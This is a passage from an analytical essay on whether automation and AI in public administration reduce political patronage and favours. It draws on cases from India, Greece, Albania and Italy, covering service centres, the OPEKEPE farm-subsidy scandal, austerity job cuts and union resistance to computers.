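The course surveys leave out most of the workforce. Drosatos, Maltezou and colleagues (2026) tried to survey Greek public employees more broadly in *Perceptions of Public Sector Employees in Greece*, published in May 2026 as part of an international project. They invited employees of ministries, municipalities, schools, research institutes and other public bodies to fill in an online questionnaire between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the invitation that Drosatos (2025) posted for the *Global AI Adoption Survey*, the questionnaire took about 15 minutes and was voluntary and anonymous.

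The questionnaire covered which AI tools people used and how often, what effect they noticed on their work, and whether they meant to keep using them. It also covered training, trust, ethical worries, employer support and who is accountable for mistakes. Unlike the course surveys, it included a section for people who didn't use AI. A ministry that wants to train everyone most needs to hear from these employees, because their reasons for not using AI may range from poor computer skills to fear of losing their jobs or their independence at work.

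The *Global Artificial Intelligence Adoption Survey* (2026), which describes the data, warns against treating the respondents as representative of the Greek public sector. An online questionnaire about AI is likely to attract people who are comfortable online and have an opinion about AI. High use among them would therefore be weak evidence that a typical municipal clerk uses it, though differences between groups of respondents, such as users with and without training, could still be informative.

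The data will become public on 30 June 2027. The researchers removed the names of respondents' organisations and grouped ages and years of service into ranges, which is sensible because a clerk in a small town hall would otherwise be easy to identify. These changes also prevent anyone from using the data to compare an overstaffed office with a busy one, or to find out whether employees who owe their jobs to a politician feel differently about AI from those who passed an examination.

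## Does automating decisions take favours out of politicians' hands?

Automation can leave a politician with fewer jobs to give to supporters, and it can also leave them with fewer favours to do for people who need something from a public office. Suppose a widow who has applied for a housing allowance knows her councillor. If the councillor can ring the benefits office and get her claim approved sooner, she may remember it at the next election. The call can work even if every clerk was hired by examination, as long as somebody in the office has discretion over the file and a reason to please the councillor.

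A government can remove favours without cutting jobs. Portugal's automatic electricity discount, for example, ended the applications without requiring anyone to cut the clerks' posts. Favours can also survive job cuts. An office that uses AI to prepare files may need only two clerks instead of three, but if those two still decide every case, a councillor can still ring them to ask for a favour.

Politicians may miss the favours more than the jobs. A mayor has only a few posts to fill each year, while thousands of residents need a permit, a certificate or a benefit, and phoning an office on a resident's behalf takes almost no effort.

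### What Indian politicians stood to lose

In 1999, Indian states began to open computerised service centres where people could get documents from several departments at one counter. In *Corruption and Reform in India* (2012), the political scientist Jennifer Bussell argues that whether state politicians opened these centres, and which services they put in them, depended on how much illicit income they stood to lose.

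Politicians get a share of petty bribes because they control officials' postings, as Bussell explains in *Corruption and Policy Outcomes in Indian States*. Clerks take money to issue documents, and officials pay their superiors for the posts that bring in more bribes. Politicians ultimately control transfers between posts. Some of the money goes to election campaigns, which candidates for state assemblies largely have to fund themselves. A 2005 survey by Transparency International India found that more than 60% of Indians had paid a bribe for a public service.

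A service centre threatens this income because applicants no longer deal with the clerk, and the computer records when each request arrived. But the centre can also win politicians votes from people who get their documents faster. Bussell therefore expected politicians to open centres where the likely gain in votes outweighed the lost money.

To test this, Bussell recorded when each of 20 major states opened its first centre. Andhra Pradesh opened its first in 1999 and West Bengal, which had similar economic conditions, in 2003. Four states had none by 2006. She used a statistical model to estimate how likely a state without a centre was to open one at any given time. Each additional point on a ten-point corruption scale reduced that likelihood by 67%. If the effect is the same along the whole scale, a state two points more corrupt than another was about a ninth as likely to open a centre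 (0.33² ≈ 0.11). CDDRL's *Jennifer Bussell on reforming Indian Public Services in the digital era*, a summary of a talk at Stanford, puts the reduction at 63% per point.

States led by the Congress Party were more than twice as likely to open a centre. Bussell had expected this because the party relied more on poor and rural voters, who had the most trouble getting documents the old way. State income, budget balances and the policies of neighbouring states did not explain when states opened centres.

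Twenty states is a small sample, and one of them had no corruption score. The corruption survey also came six years after the first centre opened, so early adopters might look cleaner because of their centres. Bussell checked this using corruption in departments that the centres rarely covered, such as the police, and got similar results. Another possible explanation is that very corrupt states are also badly run and slow to introduce anything new.

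Politicians could open a centre without giving up much. The number of services on offer ranged from fewer than ten in some states to more than forty in others. States with above-average corruption offered about 14 fewer services than those below the average, according to CDDRL. Bussell adds in the article *E-Governance and Corruption in States* (2012) that politicians who depend on bribes have reason to leave out the most lucrative services, or keep some steps on paper so that an official can still ask for money.

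Chhattisgarh's centres offered more services than those of almost any other state. These included ration cards and land records, which had both been good sources of bribes. The chief minister had inherited the project from a rival party and kept it because he expected to gain more votes than he lost. His government also added services for its own urban and middle-class voters, such as driving licences and building plan approvals.

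In Tamil Nadu, rural centres reportedly almost ended harassment and bribery by keeping applicants away from officials. This annoyed staff and elected politicians. Officials stopped supporting the centres, applications fell, and most centres closed.

Kerala had little petty corruption, but its main centres offered only ten services. A coalition governed the state, and only one of the junior parties had enough seats to bring the government down. That party's departments controlled 15 services that centres in other states offered. When Kerala's centres opened, they offered none of these, but did offer services from weaker coalition partners. So ministers seem to value control over services even where bribes are rare. This makes the argument more relevant to Greece and Italy, where people may repay a favour with a vote.

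Where the centres worked, they removed some favours. In Karnataka, people who used them got documents sooner on average, paid less and made fewer visits. Yet they rated the service as less efficient than before. Some evidently missed being able to pay an official for a same-day document, which the new rules made impossible by setting a minimum wait of seven days.

Partial automation left more room for intermediaries. The World Bank's *Corruption, Politics and Public Service Reform in the Digital Age* recounts a 2008 assessment in which India's information technology department found that people saw less benefit from online passport services than from online tax filing. Passport applicants still had to deal with officials at several stages, and many used an intermediary.

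Clerks could no longer demand a bribe for each certificate, but private companies often ran the centres, and ministers could demand much larger bribes when awarding the contracts. Bussell therefore expected states with more high-level corruption to prefer private operators.

### How favours survived in Greece's farm subsidies

The Greek agency OPEKEPE used a digital map and computerised applications to pay EU subsidies to farmers. These payments depend largely on how much eligible land a farmer uses. Applicants declare their plots, the system compares them with the map, and inspectors visit some of the farms.

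In 2008 a state body called AGROGI took on the mapping of Greece's grazing land. It later collapsed because of politically driven hiring, according to To Vima, whose account relies partly on unnamed insiders. Some of them blame private interests that wanted the work. A private company then became the agency's technical adviser.

The EU counted only grassy land as pasture, but many Greek animals graze among shrubs and trees. In 2014 the agriculture minister came up with a "technical solution" that allocated pasture to farmers without requiring their animals to be near it. It was supposed to be temporary, but ministers from rival parties renewed it for about a decade. One decision from 2016 had a handwritten instruction for officials to take land for Crete from the Peloponnese.

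This made false claims harder to spot, because a Cretan shepherd with pasture hundreds of kilometres away no longer looked suspicious. According to OT's *Greek Farming Scandal*, between 2017 and 2020 people claimed subsidies for grazing land they neither owned nor rented, and often did no farming. In September 2026 a court convicted 19 of 22 defendants from Crete who had declared land on distant islands and in northern Greece, HuffPost Greece reported.

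In 2020 the agency's president froze the tax numbers of 3,500 applicants and reported suspicious payments to prosecutors. He resigned soon afterwards. One of To Vima's sources says the agency had been running a second payment system because its managers feared that whoever controlled the main one might block payments. In his resignation letter, the president wrote that the threat of non-payment had prevented staff evaluations for about nine years. If he was right, control of the software was a source of power, because no government wants hundreds of thousands of farmers to go unpaid.

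In June 2025 the EU penalised Greece for weak controls on farm subsidies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1147* (2025) lists corrections of 392.2 million euros, and Reuters' *EU hits Greece with record fine over farmers subsidy fraud* (2025) gives the same total. Other reports put the fine at 415 million euros, which includes another 22.9 million for poor checks on cross-compliance, the environmental and other rules that farmers must follow to receive their full subsidy. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-534/25* (2025) gives this breakdown in its notice of Greece's lawsuit to annul the penalty.

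The Commission mostly calculated the fine as a flat percentage of the payments, often 5%, because it did not trust the controls, so the fine is not an estimate of how much people stole. European prosecutors estimated losses from the alleged fraud at more than 19.6 million euros in October 2025, and Greek authorities at 23 million or more, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Four Greek MPs indicted in EU farm scandal*. Both figures could rise as investigations continue.

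The government closed OPEKEPE and gave its work to the tax authority, AADE, which is independent of the agriculture ministry. This put the payments under different managers but abolished none of the agency's 624 posts, which all moved to AADE, according to its announcement of 31 December 2025. The plan was to link applications to the tax system and the land registry and to check eligibility automatically, according to pagenews.gr (2025).

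The tax authority, AADE, could compare farmers' claims with records that OPEKEPE did not hold. It examined about 3,000 cases and sent prosecutors the first 50, where people had added or removed many plots on their property declarations without a good explanation. Those 50 people had received more than a million euros in subsidies, according to The Press Project's *Prosecutor examines 50 suspected cases of illegal farm subsidies*. In January 2026 AADE paid 27.8 million euros to 24,000 farmers and held back 14 million for further checks. For the first time, it recovered earlier overpayments by deducting them from new payments.

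Officials can't tell from records alone whether a farmer's sheep exist. Capital.gr reported that the tax authority selected 195 livestock farmers for its first mass inspection in Crete. Only 75 turned up, and inspectors found violations in 22 of those cases. A database also can't show whether the other 120 had good reasons to stay away.

In July 2026 the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget, indicted 22 people over acts allegedly committed in 2021. They include four serving members of parliament, a former president of OPEKEPE, other former officials and several subsidy recipients. Three of the members of parliament are charged with instigating abuse of trust, and the fourth with instigating unlawful management of EU funds. One of the four is also charged with instigating attempted computer fraud.

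EPPO's *Greece* (2026) describes evidence that officials interfered with inspections, hid findings and altered data after the mandatory checks had finished. Prosecutors dropped the allegations against seven other serving members of parliament for lack of evidence. All 22 defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted. In late November 2026 a court decided that one of the four politicians would be tried without the Greek state as a party, according to iefimerida.gr.

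### Where somebody can still intervene

Suppose a farmer claims a subsidy for 50 hectares and the software would find only 10 of them eligible. An official who wants to help could mark the other 40 as pasture on the map before the check, exempt the farm from the check, or change the result from 10 to 50 afterwards. In each case the farmer is paid for all 50 hectares, even if the software works correctly.

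A computerised procedure therefore removes favours only if nobody inside the organisation can secretly change its inputs, exceptions or results. Politicians can also write a favour into the rule, as they arguably did in the pasture allocation for people with few animals and no land.

| What somebody can change | What happened or allegedly happened in Greece | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
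| Inputs | People declared land they neither owned nor rented | Comparing claims with tax and land records |
| The rule | Ministers separated pasture from the animals' location | Publishing the rule and who benefits from it |
| Exceptions | Officials allegedly interfered with farm inspections | Choosing farms at random and sending outside inspectors |
| Results | Officials allegedly altered data after mandatory checks | Keeping a record of changes that the agency can't edit |

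Offices can't simply abolish exceptions. The widow may have a son abroad whose situation the rule doesn't cover, so an official needs the power to correct a wrong refusal. But an official who can correct a mistake can usually also grant a favour. Requiring a written reason and a second official's approval would make favours riskier, though it would also slow honest corrections.

Automation can also move favours to a higher level. Hundreds of clerks can help a friend when local offices handle paper files, but perhaps only ten administrators can change decisions automated through a single database. A village councillor who knows none of them loses influence, while a minister who appoints the administrators' boss may gain some. Residents might see fewer favours at the counter even though the remaining ones are worth more.

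An advantage of computers over paper is that they can record who changed what and when. Such records may have helped the Greek investigation, since prosecutors allege changes at a specific stage of the process. But the records are useful only if somebody is willing to read them, and in Greece much of the pressure came from European prosecutors, who do not answer to the Greek government.

AI does little to stop politicians from handing out favours. An AI agent might flag that forty farmers have declared the same hillside, which a busy inspector could miss. But someone still decides which records it can access, what instructions it follows and what happens to its warnings. If a manager can quietly dismiss a warning, a politician only has to persuade that manager.

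### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He assigned it to oversee public contracts and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Diella had started that January as an assistant that helped people find documents on the government's service portal. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, a note by the American law firm Akin Gump, describes the appointment as symbolic because Albanian ministers must be mentally competent adult citizens.

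Diella's role in tenders is unclear. An Albanian IT expert told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence that it had begun making decisions autonomously. Almost a year after the appointment, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still said that Diella would eventually evaluate tenders. But according to the news site Charter97, a December 2025 analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Perhaps Diella helps officials with some of the work without choosing the winners, but outsiders can't easily verify this.

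The National Agency for the Information Society, AKSHI, built Diella and runs much of the state's digital infrastructure. In December 2025 an investigation by anti-corruption prosecutors led to restrictive measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The allegations are unproven, and they don't show that anyone manipulated Diella.

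Rama's promise depends on more than the AI. Nobody can bribe a language model with cash, but people choose its data and instructions and control what happens before it sees a bid. Suppose a ministry writes a tender that requires five years' experience with a product only one company sells. An AI system that scores the bids fairly will choose that company. If somebody has frightened a competitor into not bidding, the system will not have that competitor's bid to compare.

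Rama has defended the agency by saying that digital services ended queues and cut costs, according to Startmag. That may be true even if the prosecutors are right about the tenders. A portal can stop a clerk from asking for a small bribe while its managers take large ones from the companies that build it. Bussell expected this shift from petty to grand corruption in India.

### Do computer-marked examinations end patronage hiring?

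Governments can also automate hiring. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test and rank the candidates, leaving a mayor no say in the order. The Brazilian evidence suggests that this reduces favouritism, since mayors' supporters gained most of their advantage in jobs that required no examination.

Automated marking protects only the part of the process it covers. Many Italian competitions also include an oral examination, where a committee can favour a candidate more easily than in a machine-marked test. Even the machine-marked part depends on the honesty of the people who handle the answer sheets and marks. In the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, an examination board used machine-readable answer sheets to select students and public employees. Investigators alleged that some candidates left answers blank for insiders to fill in later, and that officials raised marks in the computer. The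 scandal, known as Vyapam, became so large that India's Supreme Court handed it to federal investigators in 2015.

An automated system can also preserve the advantage people gained from earlier favours, even if nobody tampers with it. If a hiring competition gives extra points for experience in the same office, somebody who got a temporary contract there through a councillor starts with an advantage. An AI system that screens applications will award those points as instructed, and the result will look impartial.

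Politicians can also avoid the examination by offering jobs that don't require it, as Greek public bodies did with fixed-term contracts. Suppose a town fills 20 posts a year, 14 by examination and six at the mayor's discretion. A new computer-marked test stops the mayor from influencing the 14, so he opens only ten permanent posts by examination and fills the other ten with one-year contracts. The examination is now fair, but the mayor controls ten jobs instead of six and decides each year whose contracts to renew.

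Contractors give politicians a less direct way to find jobs for supporters. If a town pays a private company to clean its offices, the cleaners don't take a public examination and don't appear on the town's payroll. The mayor can't hire them, but may decide whether the company gets its next contract, so the company has a reason to employ people the mayor recommends. This is harder than hiring supporters directly, because the company has to make a profit and may refuse. It would be harder still if outsiders ran the tender and checked the result.

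Automation could help to stop politicians giving out temporary jobs as favours by making it easier to select staff by test. A town can't reasonably organise a written competition for a ten-month nursery contract, and the need to hire quickly is often a good reason to skip one. But where the same qualifications matter, a computer could use scores from Greece's national examination to rank applicants for temporary posts within minutes. The mayor would still decide how many contracts to offer and whether to renew them, unless the law also took away those decisions.

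## What happened when governments cut state jobs or brought in computers?

Greek parties had long rewarded supporters with state jobs. In 2010 Greece could no longer afford to borrow on the markets. Other eurozone countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent it money, and one of their conditions was a smaller public sector. The state's permanent staff fell by 18%, from 692,907 at the end of 2009 to 566,913 at the end of 2015, according to Eurofound.

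### How Greece lost 126,000 permanent staff

A 2010 law allowed one hire for every five departures. Education, health and security were exempt at first, but a second law that year removed the exemptions. The government tightened the limit to one hire for every ten departures for 2011, and in 2012 it stopped local government from hiring until 2016.

| Year | Departures | Hires | Ratio of hires to departures |
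|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 32,072 | 2,170 | 1:14.8 |
| 2014 | 28,469 | 5,349 | 1:5.3 |
| 2015 | 15,925 | 4,437 | 1:3.6 |

These are Eurofound's figures, with the labels for hires and departures swapped, because only this reading matches the fall in staff. The state did not always keep to the legal limit of one newcomer for every five departures. In 2012 about 30,000 people left, but the number of permanent staff fell by only 17,543, which implies about 12,400 newcomers, or two for every five departures. The 2012 estimate is less reliable than the later figures because the staff register behind them began only in 2013.

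Departures of Greek state employees halved between 2013 and 2015, which limited how many jobs could be cut through attrition. Many had already retired early because they feared worse pension terms later.

A replacement ratio also cuts jobs wherever people happen to retire, whether or not the office is overstaffed. Greek teachers' unions counted 185,917 teachers in 2009 and 134,413 in 2016. They called this a fall of 34%, though their own totals give 28%. The hospital workers' union counted 26,347 vacant posts in 2015. Unions have an interest in reporting large shortages, but the health minister also asked for 1,500 doctors and 2,500 nurses in March 2016. One unfilled post could go unnoticed in an overstaffed registry but might force a hospital short of nurses to close an intensive-care bed.

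The people who stayed earned less and worked longer hours. Excluding imputed social contributions, the government's wage bill fell by 39% between 2009 and 2015, about twice as fast as the number of permanent staff. The working week rose from 37.5 to 40 hours.

### The dismissals and their reversal

Dismissals were few by comparison, but they caused much more conflict. In 2011 the government created a "labour reserve", which paid surplus employees 60% of their basic salary. Two years later the creditors wanted 15,000 compulsory exits by the end of 2014, and the government introduced a broader mobility scheme. Ministries abolished whole categories of posts, including those of school guards, municipal police and some vocational teachers. The constitution protects civil servants only while their posts exist, so the people who held these posts could then be dismissed. People in the scheme received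 75% of their pay for eight months and then lost their jobs unless another office took them.

On 11 June 2013 the Greek government announced that it was closing the state broadcaster, ERT, and took it off the air that night. More than 2,500 people lost their jobs. A government spokesman described ERT as a haven of waste, and many Greeks thought parties had used it to reward supporters. But employees occupied the building and kept broadcasting over the internet, and the smallest party in the coalition left the government. A smaller public broadcaster replaced ERT the following year.

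The left-wing party Syriza won the election of January 2015 and reopened ERT that June. Protothema reported that Syriza also planned to hire or rehire nearly 15,000 people that year, including cleaners, vocational teachers, school guards and university administrators. Another measure covered 6,000 people who had passed earlier examinations but never received a post.

Yet the permanent workforce shrank by another 9,943 people in 2015. Syriza took back many of the employees its predecessor had dismissed, but left most retired employees' posts empty. Money is one reason. The education minister later announced 20,000 new teachers by 2018, but the government suspended the plan when the creditors objected. Another reason may be that the dismissed cleaners and broadcasters were identifiable people with a protest camp, while nobody knew who would have replaced a retired teacher.

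Even if Greece had met its whole target of 15,000 exits through dismissals, those dismissals would equal only 12% of the fall in permanent staff. The real share was probably smaller, because the target also covered some voluntary departures and people in bodies that the count of permanent staff may leave out.

Much larger figures for the cuts are in circulation. According to Proto Thema's *ADEDY*, the civil servants' union confederation, ADEDY, told a press conference that the state had 936,000 employees in 2011 and 567,000 in 2016. The 2016 figure matches the count of permanent staff alone, but the 2011 figure must include other groups, such as fixed-term staff, because Greece had 646,657 permanent staff at the end of that year. The apparent loss of 370,000 jobs therefore comes from comparing counts of different groups. The employers' federation made the opposite case in 2016 with a total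 of 770,000, which evidently also included staff who weren't permanent.

### Why Greek parties fought cuts that Portuguese parties accepted

In 2011, Portugal borrowed from the same creditors as Greece. According to *The Impact of the Fiscal Crisis on Greek and Portuguese Welfare States* (Zartaloudis, 2014), both countries cut public pay and jobs, but their main parties behaved differently.

Afonso, Zartaloudis and Papadopoulos (2015), in *How party linkages shape austerity politics*, trace this to how the parties won votes. A party that attracts voters with its programme can accept budget cuts and blame the crisis. A clientelist party should be more reluctant to agree to cuts, because it needs the budget to reward its supporters and win the next election.

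The two main Greek parties, the socialist PASOK and the conservative New Democracy, had both relied heavily on clientelism. When PASOK took the first loan agreement to parliament in May 2010, New Democracy voted against it, although it had governed until the previous autumn and left a huge deficit. It dropped its opposition only as it prepared to return to government. In Portugal, the centre-right opposition let several of the Socialist government's austerity packages pass in 2010, and both parties backed the loan agreement in 2011.

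Afonso and colleagues based their finding that Greek parties were more clientelist on a survey of political scientists about how parties in their country attract voters. A newer round of the survey covered 94 countries, with an average of almost 17 experts per country (Duke University, *DALPII Dossier Greece*, 2026). The survey measures what experts believe about parties, not how many favours parties give, and experts may rate a party as more clientelist once its country is in trouble.

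The contrast between the countries was also less clear than the theory suggests. In March 2011 the Portuguese opposition rejected a fourth austerity package and brought the government down. Portuguese parties also had less to accept, since the Greek economy shrank by 26% between 2009 and 2015, far more than Portugal's. Portugal never fully tested whether state employees would tolerate dismissals, because in 2013 its constitutional court struck down a law that would have allowed the state to dismiss surplus staff.

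Afonso (2013), in *Why Portuguese parties have survived austerity where Greek parties failed*, adds that Portuguese voters couldn't blame austerity on a single party, because the Socialists had negotiated the loan and their opponents carried out its terms. In Greece, the combined vote of PASOK and New Democracy fell from 77% in 2009 to 32% in May 2012. Some voters may have left because the parties had no more jobs to give, but others had lost their own job or a third of their income, and the vote totals don't show how many were in each group.

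Two countries are too few to show how much clientelism mattered, but the comparison gives good reason to think that clientelist parties resist cuts for longer. Greece's parties still made deep cuts eventually, so clientelism did not protect the payroll from lenders who could withhold the next payment.

### Appraisal in Greece and Italy

Employees have also fought reforms that cut no jobs. If appraisals decide bonuses and promotions, a hard-working clerk without connections may gain. But if the manager doing the appraisal got the job through a party, politicians can hand out those bonuses and promotions as favours too. Some employees may therefore oppose appraisal because they fear losing out under fair marks, and others because they fear the marks will be biased.

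In 2014 Greece set quotas for civil servants' performance marks. Until then, almost everyone had received excellent marks. Under the quotas, managers could give top marks to no more than a quarter of staff and had to give low marks to 15%, even in an office where everyone did well. The minister responsible, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, was also running the mobility scheme, so employees had some reason to suspect that low marks would later be used to choose whom to dismiss. ADEDY, the public-sector union confederation, told its members to refuse to take part, and many did.

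Syriza dropped the quotas and passed a milder appraisal law in 2016, but ADEDY called for a boycott of that one as well, so the quotas were not the union's only objection. In 2025 a government led by Mitsotakis rewrote the disciplinary law for public employees and made refusing appraisal an offence. ADEDY went on strike against the bill. Even when appraisal is compulsory, a manager in a small town can still give a colleague a dishonest mark.

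Italy tried quotas earlier, in a 2009 reform named after the minister Renato Brunetta. Managers had to rank their staff. The top quarter would share half of the bonus money, the middle half would share the rest, and the bottom quarter would get nothing. In an office of 20 people with 20,000 euros to distribute, five would receive 2,000 euros each, ten would receive 1,000 each, and five would receive nothing.

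The Italian government kept postponing the ranking and never carried it out, so employees had little need to boycott it. The government froze public pay in 2010, which left little money for bonuses, and in 2011 it agreed with some of the unions to wait for the next round of contracts. A 2017 reform abolished the fixed shares before that round arrived.

Italian governments got further with dismissal for misconduct, because few people will defend a colleague who is paid while absent. After police filmed municipal employees in Sanremo clocking in and leaving, a 2016 decree gave offices 48 hours to suspend anyone caught doing this and 30 days to decide on dismissal. But public employees kept their right to reinstatement after an unlawful dismissal, which many private employees had lost. When Italy halved the provinces' staff budgets in 2015, many of the surplus employees moved to other public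 bodies and some retired.

An office that introduces AI may run into this dispute unintentionally. Software that records who handled each file also records how many files each clerk handled, which a manager could quickly use to rank them. Staff who would welcome help with their paperwork may still object to this record of their output.

### When parties give up patronage

Clientelist parties sometimes pass laws that limit patronage even when no creditors force them to. *A Game Theoretic Model of Reform in Latin American Democracies* (Geddes 1991) explains this with a model of parties in a legislature. Its main prediction is that such reforms are more likely to pass when patronage is evenly distributed among the strongest parties.

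Because a law binds every party, what matters to each is the difference between its own patronage and its rival's. In a two-party contest, a simplified version of the condition for a party to support the law is

g > v × (P − Q)

where P is the number of patronage jobs the party controls, Q is the number its rival controls, v is how many votes each job brings in, and g is the number of votes the party gains by backing a popular reform. Suppose each job brings six votes. A party with 9,000 jobs facing a rival with 3,000 would give up an advantage of 36,000 votes, and a reputation for honesty is unlikely to win that many back. If both have 6,000 jobs, neither gives up any advantage, and even a small reward from voters is enough.

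*Politician's Dilemma*, adambrown.info's reading notes on Geddes's 1994 book, says a second condition for reform is that legislators have some additional reason to give up patronage, such as widespread pressure from constituents. Geddes also predicted that further reforms are more likely where the top parties stay about equally strong.

Geddes tested the argument on Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Uruguay and Venezuela. In Colombia, the Liberals and Conservatives agreed in the late 1950s to divide government posts equally, and a civil service law soon followed. Uruguay and Venezuela also passed reforms when their two main parties were closely matched. In Chile and in democratic Brazil before the 1964 coup, the parties had less equal shares of patronage, and comparable reforms failed.

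Five countries is a small sample, and something else may explain the pattern. Colombia's parties divided the posts as part of a pact to end years of political killing, and leaders who could agree to that pact might have agreed on hiring rules anyway. Passing a law also doesn't complete a reform. Huber and Ting (2021), in *Civil Service and Patronage in Bureaucracies*, point out that a party can often easily reverse its predecessor's civil service reform, as happened in American states. The US federal government began hiring by merit in 1883, but didn't protect civil servants from dismissal until 1912 or restrict their political activities until 1939. The political scientist Merilee Grindle found that Latin American reformers often got laws passed but were then defeated when they tried to carry them out.

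Greece partly fits the theory. PASOK and New Democracy were alternating in power when parliament created the hiring body ASEP in 1994, so each could expect the other to benefit from patronage soon. But public bodies then used fixed-term contracts to avoid the examinations. Syriza fits less well. It had never governed and had few patronage jobs to lose, so it should have wanted to limit them. It may have changed its view once it expected to stay in power, though rehiring people whom its opponents had dismissed also kept a popular promise.

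### How Indian unions limited computers

In India, unions bargained over computers. The state owned the Life Insurance Corporation (LIC) and, after 1969, most of the large banks. Their clerks had secure jobs in a country with very high unemployment. The dispute is useful evidence about state jobs as income but less useful on patronage, because it was between employers and unions, and nobody accused the unions of protecting a politician's clients.

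India's Life Insurance Corporation (LIC) installed a computer in Bombay in November 1965 and ordered another for Calcutta. They were to issue premium notices, keep accounts and calculate commissions. In a debate in the lower house of parliament, recorded in *Proposed Strike by LIC Employees on 25th November, 1966* (Lok Sabha, 1966), the finance minister said the computers would eliminate 383 jobs over three years and create 225 others, for a net loss of 158. He called the effect insignificant because the LIC was creating about 1,500 new jobs a year. He also promised that nobody would lose a job or any pay, or have to move to another city.

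The union called a one-day strike anyway. It refused five invitations to talks because the LIC would not discuss scrapping the computers. One member of parliament recalled that the oil company Caltex had given similar assurances and then declared many employees surplus within about three years. Another asked whether the LIC would keep the redundant clerks idle. The minister answered that the business was growing and would need them.

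The promise protected existing employees, but the union also cared about future jobs. It kept up the pressure, and two years later the upper house was discussing another strike threat, according to Rajya Sabha's *Re threatened strike by L.I.C. employees* (1968). The Calcutta computer did not go into service. *Thinking Together* (2003), in the Communist Party of India (Marxist) weekly People's Democracy, credits the union's campaign. A former LIC employee in Business Standard's *40 years ago...And now* says the party's state government would not let the company use the machine. Both may be right, since the party supported the campaign.

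The dispute led the national government to appoint a committee on automation. Its 1972 report required employers to get labour's formal agreement before introducing computers, according to Founding Fuel's *As debate rages over AI displacing jobs, history offers some insights*.

A 1966 settlement with bank unions allowed accounting machines for specific tasks, but the unions resisted them in practice, according to a report by India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (*Report of the Committee on Mechanisation in Banking Industry*, 1984). Meanwhile, the banks grew from 220,000 employees in 1969 to 594,000 in 1980. More than a third of branches were seriously late in balancing their books. The first big change came in 1981, when an industrial tribunal allowed the Reserve Bank to use computers as long as they displaced no more than 10% of staff.

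In September 1983, 58 banks reached an agreement with three unions, according to the Lok Sabha (1984). A second agreement followed in March 1987. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee on Computerisation in Banks* (1989) sets out the terms in detail.

| What the agreements covered | Terms |
|---|---|
| Number of machines (1987) | Up to 3,500 by September 1987 and 5,700 over the next two years |
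| Memory (1987) | No more than 256 kilobytes |
| Connections (1987) | Each machine had to stand alone and do one job, such as savings accounts |
| Workload (1987) | About 400 vouchers a day, or 2,200 savings accounts, per machine |
| Place (1987) | Only busy branches, and none in rural or semi-urban areas |
| Large computers (1983) | One per bank in each city, no more powerful than the Reserve Bank's |
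| Jobs (1983) | No dismissals, and new work in the same city for displaced staff |
| Pay (1987) | An extra 350 rupees a month for machine operators |

The banks had hoped to have 30,000 machines in branches by the end of 1989, but the unions got that number cut by four-fifths. By September 1989 banks had installed 4,776 machines, of which 3,409 were in live use. Power cuts, cramped branch offices and unsuitable software also contributed to the delay.

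The ban on connecting machines may have protected more work than the limit on their number. A computer saves the most time when one entry updates the customer's account, the general ledger and the day's totals. Under the 1987 agreement, a bank needed separate machines for the account and the ledger, so someone still had to transfer figures between them. A union could seek a similar restriction on an AI agent, such as allowing it to draft letters but not to read other offices' registers.

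### How the limits ended

Public opinion changed before the agreements did. In 1984 India's bank unions had declared an "anti-computerisation" year, and the Reserve Bank's committee tactfully called its subject "mechanisation". According to Founding Fuel, the turning point was computerised railway booking, which began in 1986. Travellers no longer had to take a day off work to reserve a seat, so unions that opposed computers were now opposing something millions of people wanted.

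Bank managers still needed the unions' consent. In August 1993 the government told India's upper house that a lack of agreements with the unions had held back computerisation, and that plans to fully computerise about 400 branches depended on further talks (Rajya Sabha, 1993). A new settlement followed that year. The largest bank union still lists the settlement among its achievements because it safeguarded employees' jobs (AIBEA, 2026).

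The decisive push came from the Central Vigilance Commission, an anti-corruption body. On 27 November 1998 it instructed banks to computerise 70% of their business before 1 January 2001, a minister told the Lok Sabha. The commissioner, quoted by Rediff, said the issue had stalled between unions and managers, and argued that customers should not have to wait two weeks for a cheque to clear. Banks then computerised faster. By then they also faced new private competitors that had used computers from the start, so a slow bank risked losing customers.

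The public banks then paid about 100,000 employees, roughly one in nine, to take voluntary retirement in 2000 and 2001. The unions had delayed these job losses by a generation.

### What met resistance and what went through

| Change | What current employees stood to lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals in Greece | Their income | Occupations, a split in the coalition and rehiring in 2015 |
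| Ranked appraisal in Greece and Italy | Bonuses, promotion and perhaps security | A boycott in Greece and postponement in Italy |
| Computers in Indian insurance and banking | Familiar work and chances of promotion | Strikes, then limited use in return for job guarantees and allowances |
| Empty posts in Greece | Time, as their workload grew | Union protests, but the workforce kept shrinking |

Attrition met the least resistance because most of the people it harmed were not yet employees. Governments could therefore use attrition to automate too, but unions may still defend empty posts. In the LIC dispute, the Indian union went on strike over future jobs even though its members had been promised that they would keep their own.

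The Indian guarantees were also easy to give, because banks and insurers were growing so fast that they soon needed clerks displaced by machines elsewhere. Greece offered its employees no comparable bargain because its creditors wanted a smaller payroll. A town with a shrinking population and a fixed budget would find it hard to promise every clerk another useful job.

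## Who captured the productivity gains?

Greeks can now get many documents online that they used to collect at a counter, yet the state has about as many permanent employees as it had in 2015. If the software saved clerks time, the state did not use that time to reduce its permanent staff.

An hour saved in a public office can benefit several parties. The treasury gains if the office manages with fewer people, and employees gain if they earn more or have an easier day. Citizens gain if employees use the hour to answer them sooner. The software supplier can capture part of the gain through the price it charges, and a politician can capture part by moving the spare post to another service and choosing who fills it.

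Suppose a town has ten clerks who each cost 30,000 euros a year and work 1,600 hours. New software does a fifth of their work, which frees 3,200 hours, or two clerks' time. The licence costs 15,000 euros a year.

| What the town does | Change in yearly spending | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves two posts empty when clerks retire | −45,000 euros | The treasury |
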